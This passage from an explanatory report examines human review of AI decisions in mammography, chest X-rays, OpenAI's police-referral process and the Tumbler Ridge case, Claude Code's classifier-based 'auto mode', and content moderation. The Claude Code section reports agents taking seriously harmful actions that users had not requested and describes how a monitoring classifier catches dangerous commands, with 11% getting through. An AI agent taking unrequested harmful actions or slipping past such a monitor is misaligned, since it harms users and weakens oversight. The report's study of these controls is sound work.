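With $w = 20$, the advantage is 0.09 at a score of 0.3 and −0.02 at 0.05, so CoDoC would defer to a radiologist at 0.3 and let the AI clear the woman at 0.05. Above the cut-off, the AI would call the woman back, so deferring spares some healthy women a recall but misses the cancers that radiologists overlook. Dvijotham and colleagues put the weights on sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared), which is equivalent. Typically, the AI decides at very low and very high scores and clinicians decide in between, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

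Cancers are rare, so many cut-offs can fit a small set of past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the data across neighbouring scores to get a single answer. Smoothing worked better than a plain search for cut-offs when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, but made almost no difference with many more.

### CoDoC's results on past scans

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

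| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to two radiologists, it found about as many cancers as they did without it, with a third as many readings and fewer false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, though the specificities imply about 20%. They also describe CoDoC with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading, but that version would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

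In a US dataset with a different AI model, CoDoC lowered the number of women called back from 159 to 88 per 1,000 and halved the number of readings, while finding the same share of cancers as a single radiologist. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, too few to rule out a real loss in detection.

CoDoC did not always help. In Dhaka, 23,954 people at three screening centres had a chest X-ray and a sputum test for tuberculosis. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists read the X-rays. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not improve the two most accurate. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test answers and letting it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer, but it still barely improved on those two systems. Deferral helps only if there is a range of scores in which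 people do better than the AI, and a hospital can check for one by running the same test on its own past cases.

These data don't show that CoDoC would work in a clinic. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" because it reused decisions radiologists had made in their normal work. Radiologists who received only the deferred scans would see a harder mix of cases and might decide them differently.

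### Withholding uncertain readings

CoDoC uses the AI's disease score to decide when to defer. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom used a separate measure of certainty, because AI models are often overconfident about how likely cancer is. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the team used 41,469 past mammogram examinations from Utrecht, half to set thresholds and half to test them. The best measure was the entropy of the AI's average score for the most suspicious region.

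The AI alone decided the 38% of examinations for which its output was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. For every 1,000 women, this system would have called back 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 if two radiologists had read every examination. The AI confidently cleared only one mammogram on which radiologists had found cancer, and one of the two original radiologists had also called it clear.

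About 19% of the women called back would have been called back without a radiologist looking at their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could check these decisions too, which would add fewer than five examinations per 1,000 and reduce the saving very little. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so they would benefit less from any faster service. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* also reports that all the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment.

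Early evidence for withholding uncertain chest X-ray readings was mixed. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to look for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Withholding high-entropy predictions improved the ranking of the remaining cases in 8 of 12 combinations of finding and dataset, and worsened it in the other four. For consolidation in one dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 even though the model withheld 43% of its predictions. The preprint reports that the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83, but its four figures for the separate findings average only 0.80.

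The preprint's rule also accepted a whole image if the model was confident about any one finding, so a confident "no enlarged heart" could let through a doubtful answer about fluid. A later version withholds each finding separately. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that version's results from *Scientific Reports*. With 30% of predictions withheld, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on one dataset, which cut the balanced error by 25–36%. A June draft, *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), gave a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09 and also reported a benefit on two other datasets. The published figures imply that the balanced error among released predictions was still around 20%, so this model is far from ready to report findings by itself.

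In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026), a model got 34 of 1,000 images wrong. Its rule withheld 18 predictions, including 12 of the errors. This lowered the error rate from 3.4% for all the images to 2.2% for the remaining predictions, which still included the other 22 errors.

Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that models combining several kinds of clinical data were often uncertain when right and certain when wrong, particularly about rarer conditions. Average scores could hide this, so a hospital should check the errors among released outputs separately for each condition.

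### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in which the AI made no decisions on its own. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

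*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read each mammogram with a high score. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
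| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These matter because radiologists could have found some of them earlier. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion.

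The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding the extra cancers early may still save lives, or some may never have done harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell. It is somewhat reassuring that the gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, and that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89).

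*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If two readings per mammogram are the norm, this implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group were read by only one radiologist. The reduction could not exceed 50%, because every scan was read by at least one radiologist.

The trial does not test what would happen if an AI released results without a human reading, because a radiologist could still catch a cancer in a mammogram with a low risk score. It also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the software's help with detection. Its results support giving doubtful or risky cases more human attention, but they don't justify leaving the other cases without a human reading.

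### Telling radiologists when to trust the AI

Radiologists are prone to automation bias too. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that when an AI wrongly suggested a mammogram was clear, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference as a possible remedy for automation bias. The system sorts its readings into three zones. Radiologists can rely on the AI's finding of cancer in the first zone and on its all-clear in the second. In the third, the system is uncertain and suggests that radiologists use their own judgement.

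| | Sensitivity | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and reliability zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

These are large gains, but the study did not resemble real screening. A third of the mammograms that radiologists working alone called clear were from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where about one woman in 100 has cancer, that share is well under 1%. Radiologists may also read mammograms differently when they expect many cancers. Specificity and AUROC did not differ significantly, and Hall's summary gives the best sensitivity as 93%, not 95%. Bahl says larger studies are needed. The idea fits the wildlife experiment described earlier, in which people did best when they knew only that the model was unsure.

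### What biopsies and follow-up can verify

Radiologists' decisions largely determine who has a biopsy. A woman soon has further tests if a radiologist suspects cancer. But if only the AI flags her scan and nobody acts on its score, the case looks like a false alarm unless a cancer appears later.

Follow-up can reveal cancers that the AI flagged but radiologists did not diagnose at the time. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 305 interval cancers and found that the AI had given its highest risk score to 122 (40%) of the earlier mammograms, compared with about 9% of those from women without cancer. If researchers had compared the AI only with the radiologists' original decisions, they would have counted all 122 as AI errors.

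In ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography study, doctors immediately followed up cases the AI flagged. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and if the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to the systematic review, one radiologist and the AI together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This is better evidence about an AI working alone than the Swedish MASAI trial offers, though radiologists still read every mammogram and took part in the discussions.

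Doctors rarely verify the cases that both the AI and the radiologists call clear, because they can't justify a biopsy without a reason for suspicion. In the Norwegian study, 23 of the interval cancers had the AI's lowest risk score. Neither escalating doubtful cases nor comparing the AI's outputs with radiologists' decisions would have revealed them.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women whose mammograms radiologists had called clear but whom an AI had rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. However, the trial covered only cases on which the AI and the radiologists differed. To check the cases that both call clear, a hospital would have to offer MRI to a random sample of those women. If two in every 1,000 had a cancer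 that MRI could reveal, 1,500 scans would find about three.

The Dhaka data avoid this problem because everyone included had a sputum test, whatever the X-ray showed. Testing everyone is practical when the test is cheap and safe. The sputum test is imperfect, though, and growing bacteria from every sample would have been a stricter check.

The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. With 39 months of follow-up, the two UK radiologists in the CoDoC study had a sensitivity of 67.6%. In the US dataset, where researchers counted only cancers confirmed within 120 days, a single radiologist scored 96.7%. The patients and equipment also differed. But a short follow-up leaves out many missed cancers, while a long one includes some that were not yet visible at screening. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms,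 followed patients for 24 months and found a sensitivity of 73.9% for two radiologists. Sensitivities are therefore comparable only when researchers follow patients for about the same time.

Waiting two or three years for outcomes is too slow to catch a fault in a system already in use, so hospitals still need to compare the AI with radiologists in the meantime.

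## How do AI developers and online platforms use human review?

A company that runs a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them harmless, so it depends on automatic filters to pick out the few conversations that people read. It seldom finds out whether a user who wrote about violence would have hurt anyone, whereas a hospital can eventually check an AI's reading against a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

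### From an automatic flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company, which develops ChatGPT, handled threats in August 2025. When its systems detected a user planning to harm others, they sent the conversation to a small team trained on the company's rules. The team could ban the account, and if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might tell the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

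OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a longer review process. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools scan what users write and do. A trained reviewer reads each flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a rule violation, or pass the case on for closer human review. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it judges the risk to others imminent and credible. Users can appeal against a ban.

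OpenAI also uses human review in self-harm cases. Adults can nominate a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and reviewers find a serious safety concern.

The home insurer escalates a claim when its system has low confidence in its own answer. OpenAI's filters work more like a guardrail, escalating a conversation when they find signs of danger, and guardrails' scores are often badly calibrated. Planned attacks are also so rare that even an excellent filter will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack, and its filter flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers would receive conversations from 450 planners and about 50,000 other people. A stricter filter might flag 60% of the planners and one in 100,000 of everyone else, which would cut the reviewers' work by nearly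 90% but raise the number of planners missed from 50 to 200.

The reviewers then apply their own threshold. Suppose they work with the more sensitive filter and refer 80% of the planners and 1% of the harmless people it flags, so the police hear about 360 planners and 500 harmless people. If looser criteria raise those shares to 95% and 5%, the police hear about 428 planners and 2,500 harmless people, each of whom may get a visit from an officer who has seen their private messages. The filter misses some planners and reviewers dismiss others, so changing one threshold does not recover the planners lost at the other.

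### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had banned an account but not referred it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and reviewers considered both whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it. OpenAI did not find "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral. Employees had debated whether to make one, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by CGTN (2026).

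The filter and the escalation therefore worked for this account. A more sensitive filter would have made no difference, because the case had already reached people who could have called the police.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers misjudged the case or applied a rule that was too strict. OpenAI's later changes suggest the rule was at least part of the problem. OpenAI's criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, method or time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it discovered the account today.

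O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The letter is dated 26 February, so this work probably started before the shooting. In the letter, O'Leary did not mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company that loosens a rule can recheck past borderline cases, and doing so here might have led to a referral in time.

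The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT because she had a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public. A company that bans a dangerous user and tells nobody may lose track of them.

Without the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, the public can't judge whether other reviewers would have called the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

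### Checking a filter for something very rare

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds of its automated filters. Random sampling would hardly help find the cases the filters miss. In the example above, the more sensitive filter misses 50 planners among 500 million users. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 30 million randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Almost all of those users would have given reviewers no reason to read their private messages.

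More practical checks include sampling heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and running the filter on test conversations that experts have written to resemble real planning. After an attack, the company can also look for accounts that belonged to the attacker, which is how OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account. Each check covers only part of the problem. For example, the filter may detect expert-written conversations more easily than real ones.

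### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no figures for earlier quarters, conversations read by its reviewers, or arrests and charges. A rise in referrals could come from looser criteria, a more sensitive filter, more users or more plots, so the total alone is weak evidence of how well the process works.

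OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter the figure covers. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

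If the lawyer is right, the police had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to have. A referral is an escalation, because the police decide what to do next. They can judge a remark much better if they can see what prompted it.

OpenAI is also automating some milder responses. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats. This fits the cost rule, since ending a novelist's chat by mistake does far less harm than sending the police to their home.

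### When does a coding agent stop for its user?

In an agent product, the user is usually the reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can return control to the user by asking a question or requesting permission for an action. The user can also interrupt it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often users interrupted an AI agent in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Anthropic explains that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.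 Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions are a poor measure of Claude's errors because users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they stepped in to inform or correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

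The agent also stopped on its own for various reasons. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for a password or other access (12%), and seeking approval (11%). An agent may need a password however confident it is in its answer, so a stop doesn't always indicate doubt.

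Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This may be because it can recognize when a task is too difficult for it. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and in the benchmarks described earlier, agents often carried on without information they needed. To measure how often Claude fails to stop when it should, Anthropic could have people judge a random sample of turns in which it did not stop.

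Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in simple ones (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

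### Do users catch dangerous commands?

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. As evidence for the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe.

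An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands. Its totals imply these four counts:

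| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding a person to the classifier would have caught only 6 more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. Testers blocked 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. As with the wildlife photographs, people did worst on the cases the machine got wrong.

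The table also shows that agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a classifier's accuracy. The classifier and the testers gave the same verdict on 247 commands, an agreement rate of 23% and a kappa of about 0.02. If Anthropic had treated the testers' approvals as correct, it would have counted 800 correct blocks as mistakes and could have trained the classifier to be as lax as the testers.

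Testers in the experiment had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

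Evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission requests, and about half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance. For these users, auto mode may check actions that would otherwise go unchecked.

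### The current approval rules

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's product guide, *Permission modes*. Users can switch to manual mode, in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. They can also require the agent to present a plan before it edits anything, or write rules that make it ask before particular actions even in auto mode.

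When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, regardless of the classifier's confidence in any single verdict. Testers did badly at approving requests one at a time. People may pay more attention after a series of blocks, but the experiment did not test this.

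Claude Code also has defaults for when nobody answers. If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Programs that run the agent without a user present start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. If the developer has not provided a way to approve actions, Claude Code denies any that need approval.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The February figures therefore come from an earlier version of the product, and the agent may now ask questions less often even if its confidence has not changed.

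### Automatic removal, review and release

Online platforms have to moderate far more posts than people could read. In a common design with two thresholds, software removes posts that almost certainly break the rules, leaves up those that almost certainly don't, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

The cost rule gives both thresholds. Let $q$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $c_l$ the cost of a review, $c_u$ the cost of leaving up a bad post and $c_d$ the cost of taking down a good one. If reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest choice when

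$$\frac{c_l}{c_u} < q < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_d}.$$

Suppose a review costs $0.50, leaving up a bad post costs $10, and taking down a good one costs $5. The platform should leave up posts whose probability of being bad is below 0.05, remove those above 0.90, and have people decide the rest. For death threats, leaving up a bad post might cost $100, and the lower threshold would fall to 0.005. Platforms therefore need different thresholds for different rules. They also need calibrated scores, which is why Bachar and colleagues trained a separate model to predict moderation errors.

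The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which could reveal that a system is less accurate in Maltese than in English.

The meaning of an error rate depends on how a platform calculates it. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of their authors appeal, and reviewers restore 2,000 posts. The platform could report that it reversed 2% of its automatic removals or 40% of those that users appealed. Neither figure is the true error rate, because many people never appeal. If assessors judged a random sample of 1,000 removals blind and found 60 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 6%.

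Appeals against removals also don't identify bad posts that the software left up, just as rescoring requests in Texas identify only scores that were too low. To estimate how often the software misses bad posts, a platform has to sample the posts it left up, giving extra weight to those that many people saw. Comparing two platforms requires knowing which posts each one sampled and who judged them.

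### One product with both triggers

Amazon built escalation and random sampling into one product, Augmented AI, which it launched in 2019. Customers using it with Textract, Amazon's software for reading documents, could send a form to people for review if the confidence score for an important field fell below a threshold. They could also send a randomly chosen percentage of all forms.

These settings cover both rows of the insurer's table, since the random percentage includes confident outputs. But in the standard layout for forms, reviewers saw the software's extracted values and corrected them where necessary, so their review of the random sample was not blind. If a reviewer glances at "£1,250" and accepts it, the value counts as correct even if the form says £1,520. To get an independent estimate of the error rate, a customer would have had to hide the extracted values from reviewers on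 the randomly sampled forms and keep those forms separate from the low-scoring ones in the calculation.

### What do developers disclose?

Texas publishes how many answers go to people, why they go, and how often the engine and people agree. The developers' documents described above contain fewer of these figures.

| | Share of cases that people handle | Comparison of person and system | Sample size |
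|---|---|---|---|
| Texas short answers | 27.8% | 87.1% agreement on random answers | 9.8% of answers |
| OpenAI's referral figure | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's February study | Users interrupt 5–9% of turns | Not given | 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns |
| Anthropic's August experiment | Does not apply | 13.6% of dangerous commands caught by people, 89% by the classifier | 1,053 commands |

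Anthropic's experiment is the closest of the three to dual assessment, because a person and a classifier judged the same commands. It improves on dual assessment in one respect, because the researchers knew the right answer. But it took place outside normal use, so it can't measure how often dangerous commands arise in real projects or how many of those the classifier misses.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. These counts show how much enforcement there is, but not how much of it is correct.

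Rijo reports that the company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. The company has not said which measures the report will include.

The referral figure would be much easier to interpret alongside the number of conversations that the filters flagged, the share that reviewers dismissed, and the rate at which two reviewers agreed when they judged the same conversation separately. None of these figures would identify a user. The agreement rate matters most for borderline cases like the Tumbler Ridge account, where employees debated a referral. If reviewers often disagree on such cases, whether a user is referred to the police depends partly on which reviewer reads the conversation.
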